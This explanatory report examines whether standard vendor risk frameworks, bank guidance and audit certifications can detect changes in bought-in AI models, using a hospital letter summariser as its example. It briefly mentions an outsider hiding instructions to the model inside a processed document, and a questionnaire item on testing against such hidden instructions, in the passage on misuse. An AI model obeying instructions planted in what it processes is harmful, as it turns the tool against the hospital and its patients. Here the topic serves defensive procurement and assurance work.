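# Whether generic vendor risk frameworks can capture the risks of adaptive AI models

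## What vendor risk assessment checks, and how AI models change after purchase

Vendor risk management, which banks and their regulators call third-party risk management, is how an organisation selects, checks, contracts with, monitors and eventually leaves its suppliers. Organisations do it because they remain responsible for work they outsource. If a hospital's records supplier loses patient files, the patients and the regulator will hold the hospital responsible first. So most large organisations employ people to check, before a purchase and at intervals afterwards, whether a supplier can do the work, protect the data, obey the law and stay in business.

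Vendor risk assessment methods were developed for products that change slowly and visibly, such as a payroll service or accounting software that gets a new version every few months with release notes. AI models fit this pattern badly. Many are adaptive, meaning their behaviour can change after purchase through updates, retraining or learning in use. People also keep finding abilities in them that nobody had tested for.

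Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises discharge letters, which a ward sends to a patient's family doctor when the patient goes home. The software vendor that sells the tool did not train the model it uses. The tool sends each letter over the internet to another company, the developer, which runs a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many products depend on) and sends back the summary. The hospital has a contract with the vendor but not with the developer.

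### The five stages

In June 2023, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in issuing detailed guidance on how banks should manage suppliers and other third parties. The guidance does not have the force of law and does not apply to hospitals, but its five stages (planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination) are close to what any large buyer goes through.

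During planning, before it commits to a supplier, the bank works out why it wants to outsource the job, what that will cost, what customer information the supplier will handle, and how it would move the work elsewhere if things went wrong. It also decides how much scrutiny the arrangement needs. The agencies want closer oversight of "critical activities", such as those that would expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier failed or that would significantly affect customers. A hospital using the same test would probably rank the letter summariser high, since a busy family doctor may read only the summary.

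The next step is due diligence, the investigation of a supplier before signing. The OCC guidance lists fourteen headings for it, including the supplier's business strategy, finances, key staff, information security, insurance, physical security and reliance on subcontractors. Nearly all of them concern the company rather than its product. The agencies do address the product by asking the bank to judge whether the supplier can "perform the activity as expected", but they leave the bank to work out how to judge this. They accept that some suppliers will not answer. The bank should then record what it could not learn and look for other evidence, add its own controls, or choose a different supplier.

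Choosing a different supplier is difficult in practice. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' complaint that core service providers, which supply banks' central systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. If banks struggle to get answers from long-standing suppliers, a hospital can expect little from a foundation model developer it has no contract with.

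The contract makes expectations binding. The agencies list seventeen topics for this stage, including service levels, audit rights, notice of security breaches, subcontracting, liability, and the terms on which either side can end the contract. A buyer could use the service-level clause to set a minimum quality for the summaries, and the guidance does not discourage this.

After signing the contract, the bank monitors the supplier, either continuously or at intervals. Bank staff typically read reports on the supplier's performance, meet the supplier's representatives, and test the bank's own safeguards. Sometimes they also test the supplier's controls directly. The agencies list fourteen things to watch, including changes in the supplier's strategy, finances, insurance, key personnel and subcontractors. The last stage, termination, covers moving the work, getting data back or having it destroyed,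 and cutting off the supplier's access to the bank's systems.

These stages carry over to AI with little change. ISACA (2025), a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, published a six-step version for AI suppliers that Mary Carmichael and Dooshima Dabo'Adzuana presented at a security conference. It splits planning in two but otherwise keeps the same sequence. It adds to the content of the steps, mainly monitoring, where the presenters want the buyer to audit whether the model still performs as expected. Dabo'Adzuana nonetheless argued that traditional risk management models are no longer enough for third-party AI, because AI brings biases, hallucinations, drift and changes in the supply chain.

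Some commenters on the draft of the 2023 guidance asked for more material on artificial intelligence. The OCC and the other bank regulators declined to add specific topics because they said a broad, principles-based text already "captures the full range of third-party relationships". They are right about scope, since an AI vendor is plainly a third party, but their answer leaves open whether a bank that followed all of the guidance would find out that a model had changed. Banks also follow separate guidance on models, which the agencies replaced in April 2026, according to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

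The 2023 guidance still stands in early December 2026, though probably not for long. On 11 September, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement. They will rescind the old guidance only when they finalise the new one, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December.

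The proposal would drop the lists of factors for contracts and monitoring and give more deference to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks. It would also replace the category of critical activities with what Morrison Foerster describes as a class of "higher-risk" relationships, those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material harm to the bank's finances. That definition suits a supplier whose service might fail. It is a poor fit for a model that keeps running but gets worse without obvious signs, because on a natural reading nothing has been disrupted. However, banks would have more freedom to put their effort into testing models instead of filling in inventories.

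### Questionnaires, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Most buyers send a supplier a questionnaire and collect existing documents from outside auditors, most often a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, rather than inspecting the supplier themselves.

A security questionnaire is a long list of questions about a supplier's practices. Some buyers write their own, and many use a standard set, such as the SIG from the industry group Shared Assessments or the CAIQ from the Cloud Security Alliance. The vendor's staff fill it in, so the buyer receives an interested party's account of its practices on a certain date. That account has some value, particularly if the contract holds the vendor responsible for false answers. But nobody outside the vendor has checked the answers, and they cover only the questions asked.

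For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a routine safeguard, such as closing a departing employee's account within a day or having a second engineer approve each code change. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

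The security criteria cover change management, but the auditor checks only that the vendor's staff authorised, tested and approved changes as the vendor's procedures require. An update that made the summaries worse could pass every one of those steps, and the auditor would correctly report that the control had worked. The processing integrity criteria are closer to the hospital's concern because they cover whether a system processes data completely and accurately. However, they are optional, and the auditor judges the system against the vendor's own specification. A vendor may also have the auditor "carve out" the companies it depends on. The auditor's opinion then excludes the developer's controls, and the hospital has to ask for the developer's own report.

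ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which a company finds and treats its security risks. A certification body audits the company, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns for a lighter audit each year. The certificate confirms that the system meets the standard within a stated scope, which may be the whole company or a single office. Buyers usually see the certificate but not the auditor's findings. They can learn very little from it about how any one product performs, because the audit assesses how the company manages security.

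Regulators saw part of this problem. The OCC guidance advises banks to consider whether the scope and results of such reports are relevant to the activity they are buying. For the hospital, the reports help assess whether strangers can read the letters, a serious concern they were made to address, but they have almost no bearing on whether a summary leaves out a blood thinner.

The table below lists typical questions, with invented but plausible answers for the letter summariser. The last column shows whether each answer would have to change if the vendor moved to a new version of the model.

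| Question | What the hospital would record | Would a new model version change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Do you encrypt patient data in storage and in transit? | Yes, both | No |
| Do you hold a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate? | SOC 2 Type 2, covering the previous year | No |
| Which subcontractors handle our data? | A cloud host and the model developer | Only if the new model came from a different company |
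| Do you use our data to train models? | No | No |
| Do you have a documented process for managing changes? | Yes | No, since the update would go through that process |
| How soon will you report a security breach? | Within 72 hours | No |
| Do you test your disaster recovery plan? | Yes, every year | No |

So the vendor could replace the model that writes the summaries, and every answer in the file could stay true. The file would not include the model version, the vendor's instructions to the model, how often summaries omit a medicine, or when anyone last measured that. The hospital could ask for all of these, but those answers too would be part of a point-in-time assessment, which describes the product as it was on the day the assessment was written.

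### Six ways the product can change

The most obvious change is a new model version. The developer trains a successor, and the vendor switches to it by choice or because the developer is retiring the old one. Sometimes the model changes without the vendor doing anything. If the vendor's software requests the model by a general name, the developer can assign that name to a newer version, unless it has promised to keep serving one named version (version pinning). Developers normally announce new versions and retirement dates to their direct customers. The hospital is not a direct customer, so it depends on the vendor to pass the news on.

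Further training alters an existing model. The developer may retrain the model to correct a fault or adjust its manner. The vendor may also train a copy, for example on several thousand sample letters so that the summaries follow medical conventions. Customers don't always hear about these changes. A developer may describe them in release notes or may release the retrained model under the old name, and a vendor has little commercial reason to tell customers about each round of training.

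The vendor can also change the product's behaviour without changing the model. With each letter, it sends the model standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which might set a maximum length for the summary and ask for medicines first. Separate programs called filters often block or rewrite what goes into or comes out of the model, and these may belong to the vendor or to the developer. An engineer can edit an instruction in a minute. If someone shortens the maximum length because doctors complained of long summaries, the model may leave out the follow-up appointment to fit the new limit. Companies tend to treat such edits as everyday configuration, and buyers seldom hear of them.

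Serving hardware and software are the least visible part. A model is a very large set of numbers, and the developer or its cloud host can run the same numbers on different chips, or round them more coarsely to save money. Rounding slightly alters the scores by which the model ranks possible next words. The ranking usually stays the same, but it may flip when two words are nearly tied. Because every word depends on the words before it, one early flip can alter the rest of the output. Most such differences are harmless. Developers and hosts rarely announce these changes, presumably because they don't intend them to affect the model's behaviour.

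Many products also retrieve documents and add them to the letter before the model processes it. The hospital's summariser might look up a list of local abbreviations or the hospital's list of approved drugs. The vendor, an outside publisher or the hospital may edit these sources. Even the hospital's own edits can go unnoticed as changes to the summariser, because the pharmacy department that keeps the drug list may not know that the summariser uses it.

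Last, a product can learn from use. In the literal form, the vendor's system keeps adjusting the model's numbers as customers use it. In a simpler form, which needs no training, the product stores a doctor's correction to a summary and gives it to the model as an example the next time a similar letter comes in. In both forms, the vendor designs the mechanism and the hospital staff's ordinary work triggers the changes, so nobody decides on each one. The vendor might tell a buyer about the feature at the time of sale, but would not normally send a notice each time it had an effect.

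According to ISACA, a product that appears to come from one vendor typically involves several parties. Gözüküçük-Ugurlu writes in *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains* that procurement and legal teams take comfort from stronger contract language while deeper dependencies on outside parties go unaddressed.

Suppose the hospital's lawyers borrowed the notice clause that the OCC guidance suggests. The vendor would have to report significant strategic or operational changes, such as mergers, acquisitions, divestitures, use of subcontractors, changes in key personnel and "other business initiatives that could affect the activities involved". The clause would apply if the vendor switched to another developer, because that developer would be a new subcontractor. If the vendor moved to the same developer's next model, only the catch-all at the end could apply, and the vendor could argue that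 a routine upgrade is not a business initiative. An edited instruction or a new type of chip fits the wording even less well. The vendor also cannot report a change that the developer never told it about, whatever the clause requires.

### Behaviour drift and data drift

People in the field often use "model drift" for any decline in an AI product after purchase. The term covers two things that a buyer needs to tell apart because their remedies differ.

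Behaviour drift is a change in how a product handles the same inputs after part of it has changed. Data drift is a loss of performance because the inputs or the world changed while the model stayed the same. It would be data drift if the hospital opened a children's ward and the summariser handled the new letters badly. If the summariser starts leaving out allergies from the kind of letter it used to handle well, and the vendor changed models last week, the cause is very likely behaviour drift.

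A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $q_t(x)$ be the share of letters of type $x$ that the hospital sends at time $t$. Let $p_t(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the product turns letter $x$ into summary $y$, and let $\ell_t(x,y)$ be how bad that summary is by the medical standards of the day. The average error is then

$$R(t) = \sum_x q_t(x) \sum_y p_t(y \mid x)\, \ell_t(x,y).$$

Behaviour drift is a change in $p_t$. Data drift is a rise in $R$ that comes from $q_t$ or $\ell_t$ while $p_t$ stays fixed. All six kinds of change in the previous section act on $p_t$ if retrieval sources count as part of the product. Counting them that way is a choice, but a sensible one for a buyer, who sees the same letter produce a different summary.

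The hospital can therefore test roughly for changes in the product by keeping a set of old letters and running them again. If the product now does worse on them by the same standard, something in it has changed. If it does as well as before but doctors complain about this month's letters, the hospital should check whether the letters it receives have changed. Because $p_t$ is a probability, one odd result doesn't prove that the product has changed. Models usually generate text partly at random, so an unchanged product can summarise the same letter in two different ways. Panellists at a vendor-risk summit may have had this partly in mind when they warned that AI's randomness can undermine due diligence, as reported in Compliance Week's *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (2026).

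Behaviour drift can also be an improvement on average. An update may reduce average error across all of a vendor's customers while making the product worse at the one task a particular ward relied on. The vendor could then honestly describe the update as an improvement.

### Three risks and three views

Behaviour drift is the risk that follows most directly from all this, but emergent capabilities and misuse are related risks. An emergent capability is an ability that nobody designed in or predicted, and that people discover only through testing or use. The hospital bought a summariser, but the underlying foundation model can do much more than summarise, and neither the hospital nor the vendor has a full list of its abilities. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, by a customer, an employee or an outsider. An employee might use the tool to find the records of a well-known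 patient, or an outsider might hide instructions to the model in a document that ends up in a letter.

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) assign responsibility for both of these risks mainly to developers. They ask developers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuses and to have testers attack a model to look for dangerous capabilities and other emergent properties. They also propose that each organisation in the chain take on the assessment tasks it has enough information and ability to do. Under that rule, much of the work falls to a company the hospital has no contract with.

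There are three main views of what buyers should do about the three risks. The first is that existing vendor risk frameworks are enough if buyers extend their questions to cover AI. The second is that buyers need change control, the right to hear of a change, test it and hold it back before it reaches their users. Medical regulators do something similar when they authorise some devices together with a predetermined change control plan. The third is that the developer holds the decisive facts, so somebody has to assess the developer directly instead of relying on the vendor's account.

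## The view that existing frameworks are enough if their questions are extended

People who hold the first view can accept that the hospital's file contains almost nothing useful about the summaries, but they blame the questions. Under any vendor risk framework, a buyer can ask which model version writes the summaries or how often they omit a medicine, and already has a process for acting on a bad answer. On this view, buyers need better questions, tighter contracts and more frequent monitoring, and the staff who already assess suppliers can do the work.

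### The case for a single process

The 2023 US bank guidance sets out principles that already include continuing monitoring, notice of significant changes, oversight of subcontractors and audit rights. A firm that collects a SOC 2 report once a year and files it is applying them badly, whether the vendor supplies an AI model or payroll services.

There is some evidence that firms run these programmes poorly. Today's General Counsel's *How AI Vendors Are Reshaping Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which only 15% of leaders expressed high confidence in the data behind their programmes. KPMG sells advice on third-party risk, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems, but even a much higher figure would suggest that poor execution explains some of what people blame on the frameworks. It would also make it harder to believe that more questions will help,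 if the people running the programmes don't trust the answers they already have.

In the article, Thomas Humphreys of Mitratech, a firm that sells compliance software, wants buyers to bring AI vendors into their existing programmes through an inventory of AI suppliers, risk ratings, contract reviews and continuous monitoring. Buyers could then meet several sets of rules with one assessment instead of running a separate process for each regulator.

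There are good practical reasons to extend the existing framework rather than create a separate one for AI. AI often arrives as a new feature in a product the buyer already owns. If a hospital had a separate AI review, its staff would have to decide which team should handle a records system that had just gained an AI drafting feature, and the vendor would probably have to answer questions from both. Each team might also assume that the other had checked the vendor's subcontractors. With a single process, one person is responsible for the vendor relationship and can withhold payment or end the contract.

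A single process also keeps responsibility with the buyer, where the law usually puts it. Under the replacement guidance that regulators proposed in September, banks would remain liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated activities, according to Morrison Foerster. Banks may struggle to pass the cost on. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that vendors cap their liability at twelve months of fees, and that since January insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Buyers who will bear most of the loss have a strong reason to investigate before signing.

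Vendor assessment has also coped with a similar change. When companies moved their systems to cloud providers, they could no longer inspect the machines, and the provider changed the software without asking them. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its CAIQ questionnaire, auditors widened their reports, and most buyers kept using their existing assessment teams rather than setting up a separate discipline. However, a developer that replaces a model usually intends its behaviour to change, whereas a cloud provider that patches a server intends the customer's software to behave as before, and customers tend to notice quickly if it does not.

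Buyers would also be worse off if they replaced the old security review with an AI review. An AI vendor, like any other business, runs on other companies' software, and a weakness in that software can let outsiders into its systems. Questions about model versions or training data do not cover this risk, but ordinary questions about subcontractors and access rights are at least relevant to it.

### The added questions and the risks they reach

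Several organisations have already written the extensions. The SIG questionnaire, which Shared Assessments revises every year and licenses to subscribers, now includes a section on AI. It mainly covers how the vendor governs AI, including whether it has a policy, who is accountable, where its data comes from, and how people oversee the output. The most useful additions for the hospital require the vendor to disclose where its product uses AI and whose model it runs on.

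The Cloud Security Alliance went further in July 2025, when it published the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 controls in 18 areas, with a matching questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. Seventeen of the areas come from the Alliance's cloud catalogue and only model security is new, which fits the view that AI needs additions to an existing framework. The matrix also divides responsibility among the companies in the chain, including the cloud host, the model provider, the application provider and the customer. The hospital using the letter summariser could therefore see which controls its vendor leaves to the developer.

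The older cloud questionnaire already required vendors to state whether their service agreements prohibit changes that directly affect the customer's own environment unless the customer has authorised them. A vendor could answer yes and still switch models without authorisation, because the model runs in a service that all its customers share and arguably isn't part of any one customer's environment. The hospital would have to reword the question to name the model.

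ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023, does for AI management roughly what ISO 27001 does for information security. A certified company has policies, assigned roles, impact assessments and reviews covering the AI it builds or uses. Humphreys calls the standard a practical benchmark for judging how mature a vendor's governance is. One of its 38 controls calls for a process to ensure that what the company buys from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. Under the accompanying guidance, the company should require corrective action from a supplier whose AI does not perform as intended. If the hospital's vendor held this certificate, an auditor would have checked that the vendor had some process for supervising the developer, which the hospital cannot supervise itself.

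However, the auditor would have checked the process, not the summaries. A company may also leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability, so a buyer should ask for that document as well as the certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists outcomes an organisation should reach, which a buyer has to turn into questions. Govern 6 covers policies for risks from third-party software and data, and contingency plans for failures of high-risk third-party systems. Map 4 covers identifying the risks of every component, including those the organisation bought. Manage 3 covers regular monitoring of third-party resources and includes a separate item on the pre-trained models a product is built on. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted the framework for developers,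 reproduce two items that are less specific to suppliers but at least as useful to a buyer. One is a procedure for responding to a previously unknown risk once it is identified, and the other is a working way to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with suggested actions under each outcome. Several would strengthen a vendor contract. The profile suggests that buyers secure the right to evaluate a supplier's generative AI processes, check suppliers against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities, and test their fallback arrangements, which may mean doing the job by hand again. It also suggests that they reassess a third-party model when they use it for something the initial testing did not cover.

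The table shows how the hospital might word some of these items for its vendor. The wording is illustrative and does not come from the documents.

| Sample question | Where the idea comes from | Which risk it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Whose model does the product use, and which named version? | SIG, NIST Map 4 | Behaviour drift, as a baseline for later comparison |
| Can you change the model, its instructions or its filters without our consent? | AI-CAIQ | Behaviour drift |
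| What do you test when the developer releases a new version, and what result would stop you from switching? | ISO 42001 supplier control | Behaviour drift |
| How do you monitor the underlying model in use, and will you send us the results? | NIST Manage 3 | Behaviour drift; emergent capabilities only if they happen to show up |
| Who reassesses the product if our staff start using it for something you did not test? | NIST generative AI profile | Emergent capabilities, in part |
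| If someone finds a risk that nobody had foreseen, who can switch the product off, and how fast? | NIST Manage 2 | Emergent capabilities and misuse, after discovery |
| How have you tested the product against instructions hidden in the documents it processes? | AI-CAIQ model security | Misuse by outsiders |
| Which uses do you forbid, and how would you notice an employee breaking the rule? | ISO 42001, SIG | Misuse by customers and employees |

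The extended questions cover behaviour drift best. A vendor that answered the first four fully, and kept its answers up to date, would give the hospital most of what was missing from its file. The questions on misuse are decent too, although the vendor can answer only for the misuse it sees, and perhaps only the developer sees a pattern of abuse across many customers. The coverage of emergent capabilities is thin, because a vendor can describe an excellent procedure for handling unforeseen risks even if nobody has looked for any.

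How much a question achieves also depends on what the buyer accepts as an answer. A vendor can answer "Do you test new versions?" with a yes that would stay true through every update, just like the answers in the old file. If the buyer instead says "Send us the omission rate on these two hundred letters, before and after each change", the vendor has to supply a number that can get worse. Defenders of the first view can fairly say that this is still a vendor risk question, and that any bank following the 2023 guidance could ask it. But the buyer is then running a testing programme, which needs sample letters, doctors to mark the summaries and a vendor willing to wait for the result, and few questionnaire teams have any of these.

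### What US bank regulators did in April 2026

US banking is a hard test for this view, because supervisors there have long had separate guidance on models as well as on suppliers. This gave banks an unusually strong starting point for extending an existing framework to AI suppliers. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the model guidance, known as SR 11-7, in 2011 for statistical tools such as credit scores. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it required banks to review each model at least once a year, obtain evidence of how vendors had developed their models, validate those models independently and keep contingency plans in case a vendor failed them. It also made vendors responsible for monitoring their models' performance and disclosing the results to clients.

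On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced it. The new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as starting a payment, as well as producing text). *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the guidance, explains that such models are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to conventional statistical models and other AI, so it covers a fraud score that a bank buys from a vendor but not a bought-in chatbot. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

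In a short section on vendor models, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods as proprietary, but maintains that the same principles still apply. It says banks should validate the product, using their own staff or outsiders, which includes understanding the model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. They should then monitor the model and compare its outputs with real outcomes to see whether it is still accurate, reliable and fit for purpose. They should also document and justify any customisation.

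Specialists disagree about whether this is more or less demanding for banks than before. Sullivan & Cromwell considers it less demanding and notes that the agencies removed the explicit requirement for contingency plans. Charles River Associates (2026), a consulting firm, reports that the agencies raised the standard for understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness and documentation, and that banks relying heavily on outside models are worried. Both can be right, because the agencies named several difficult things for a bank to understand but dropped much of the detail on how to gain that understanding, and they attached no penalty for falling short.

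The monitoring advice is the most relevant part for a generative product. If the guidance had covered a tool like the letter summariser, a bank would have had an official reason to keep comparing summaries with letters after the purchase, which is how it would notice behaviour drift. The agencies kept that advice for credit scores but excluded generative products, which change more often.

The excluded systems still fall under general duties. In a footnote to the guidance, the agencies direct banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything outside the guidance's scope. In another footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The 2023 third-party guidance also covers AI vendors for now. Consumer protection and privacy laws apply whatever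 technology a bank uses.

The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. More than seven months later, there is no sign they have published it.

### A gap, or deliberate reliance on general principles

The American Banker column on unanswered questions accepts that rules written for predictable statistical models fit language models badly and that the OCC was right to remove them, but it objects that the agencies put nothing in their place. Examiners can still demand to see how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, but the bank has no official guidance on what would satisfy them. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had urged the government to clarify how existing guidance on models and third parties applies to banks and service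 providers that use AI. Six months later, its members learned that the model guidance did not apply to the AI they were most unsure about.

On the other reading, the agencies chose to rely on general principles. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues this on the grounds that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework and that existing risk management expectations apply in the meantime. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise holds that examiners have tools they can already use. Supervisors' behavior fits this reading. By June they were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, put the first view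 into practice by publishing questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The clearest evidence of intent is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide the OCC published for its own examiners on 4 November. The title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The guide applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and one of its sixteen components is third-party and vendor risk. In it, the OCC tells examiners not to treat the technology as a separate category of risk, since it adds to operational, compliance and credit risks that banks already manage. It suggests that banks rate a use by its possible consequences, not by how advanced the model is. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced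 model that only helps staff draft documents.

The November guide also deals with change more directly than the older material. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may reassess each use when material changes occur, and may adapt its model checks to how fast a system changes and how far it depends on "third-party or continuously updated models". The bank may also monitor for rare failures that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. This matters for a summariser that is right on almost every letter but sometimes leaves out a blood thinner.

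The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the guide and has set no new requirements, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) also reports. A bank that wanted its vendor to report model changes could cite the guide to show that this is sensible, but could not say that the regulator requires it. This weakens a small bank's position when it negotiates with a large developer.

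The agencies probably meant to rely on existing frameworks. The critics are still right that banks lack a standard for validating a generative model they bought. But the April exclusion may have changed less than it first appears, because the old guidance covered models with quantitative output and so arguably already excluded tools that write summaries.

General duties also depend on supervisors being able to enforce them, which has become harder. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, the same ground for action that the April guidance preserves. The OCC (2026) said its accompanying measures would focus attention on the most significant risks. According to Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, the rule makes it harder to criticize a bank formally and leaves banks more responsible for managing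 other risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called for regulators to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks. If a vendor's update made a bank's chatbot slightly worse for a few thousand customers, the problem would probably be too minor for formal criticism under the new rule. The bank would have to find the fault itself, with whatever questions and tests it had chosen.

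## The views that buyers need change control, or that developers must be assessed directly

A buyer can ask every question in the extended questionnaires and still have a file that describes an outdated model. People who favour change control attribute this to the file being about the supplier, so that the buyer renews it on the supplier's schedule, usually once a year. They want the file to cover one version of the model in one configuration, and to expire when either changes.

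### Treating each model version as a new product

Software engineers have developed this idea further than procurement teams have. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in large companies, recommends treating a move to a new model as a "first-class release event" rather than routine maintenance. A vendor's instructions to the model work as a specification, and a newer model may follow them more strictly, refuse more requests or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently. Many products call the model several times for each request, and the guide recommends retesting every step. The letter summariser might use one call to sort letters by specialty and another to write the summary. If a new model sorted letters badly, the summaries would be worse even if the model could summarise correctly sorted letters well.

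Change control starts with version pinning. The vendor has to request the model by a snapshot name, which always refers to the same version, rather than by an alias, which the developer can move to a newer one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, includes reliance on an alias. The remedy is to use a snapshot name, record it with every run, and change versions only through a controlled process.

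The model behind an alias can change many times. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced one DeepSeek alias through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also scored what nine developers disclose about changes. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which version each alias pointed to. The hospital cannot pin a version itself because the vendor's software chooses the model, so it would need a contract clause requiring the vendor to use snapshot names and report them.

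Once the vendor has pinned a version, the model changes only when someone decides to update it, and the buyer can ask for a regression test first. The test runs a fixed set of cases before and after a change to see whether anything got worse. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that a firm using a model write measurable rules for acceptable behaviour, group its test cases by type of risk, and hold back any update that breaks a rule in any group. In their example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format its output correctly every time and commit no security violations. They keep the groups separate because a better average can hide a serious failure. The hospital, for example, might tolerate clumsy wording in one letter in ten but no letter that leaves out a blood thinner.

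Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Tasks with strict output formats broke more often between versions than database or login code did. The trial shows that a small team can run such tests, but it doesn't show that the tests catch most problems. The researchers set their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell whether a set of test cases is broad enough.

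If a new version passes the tests and then fails on the ward, the vendor needs to be able to roll back to the old one. It can do this only while the developer still serves the old version. The vendor must also have kept the old instructions, because wording adjusted for the new model may not suit the old one.

The hospital would keep a short file for each version, recording the snapshot name, the vendor's instructions, the filter settings, the test results and who accepted them. Information on the vendor's finances, insurance and security could stay in the ordinary supplier file, which would not need renewing every time the model changed.

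If every change reopened the assessment, the hospital would have to retest whenever an engineer reworded an instruction. Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded rule for regulators that a contract could also use. A developer would have to re-evaluate the system fully if a change moved its measured abilities or refusals past a threshold, or gave it a new dangerous ability. If the system's answers to a large set of fixed prompts drifted, the developer would update the documentation. For edits to components such as system prompts, filters and retrieval sources, the developer would only have to log the change and disclose it within a set time. The numerical thresholds are illustrative. The lightest duty, which would cover a shortened length limit, may be too light for a hospital, which would probably want to rerun at least its most critical letters after such an edit.

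### What the large developers promise

Change control works only if developers keep old versions running long enough for customers to test new ones. The table compares the public terms of four large companies. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms are from late 2026, but the Microsoft and Google terms are from May 2026 and may have changed since.

| Company | Notice before retirement | How long a version lasts | Exceptions and limits |
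|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | No fixed term | Faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Each active model has a tentative earliest retirement date | Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service set different dates |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days for generally available models | 18 months from launch, or 12 for some models | Emergency retirement for security or compliance reasons |
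| Google | Announces the date once the next stable version is out | Varies by model | Blocks new access a month before retirement |

Customers do not always get the stated minimum notice. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and of their smaller variants, on 14 January 2027. Three months is half the minimum for generally available models, and the announcement gives no reason. One complaint on OpenAI's community forum is that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI may class these models as specialised variants, but a vendor relying on the policy could reasonably have planned for six months.

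Terms can also get worse between one contract and the next. In September 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed availability for at least a year after launch. The page now promises 60 days' notice, and the company gives little more than that. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later.

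Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is unusually specific about what a pinned version means. The company keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and configuration behind an existing model name fixed, but it changes the surrounding systems, including the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers that screen them and the logic that picks each word. It warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The differences are not always minor. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account of faults in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to one model. Microsoft promises more, saying that its security patches to generally available models do not affect outputs, but a buyer would be wiser to plan for the kind of changes Anthropic describes.

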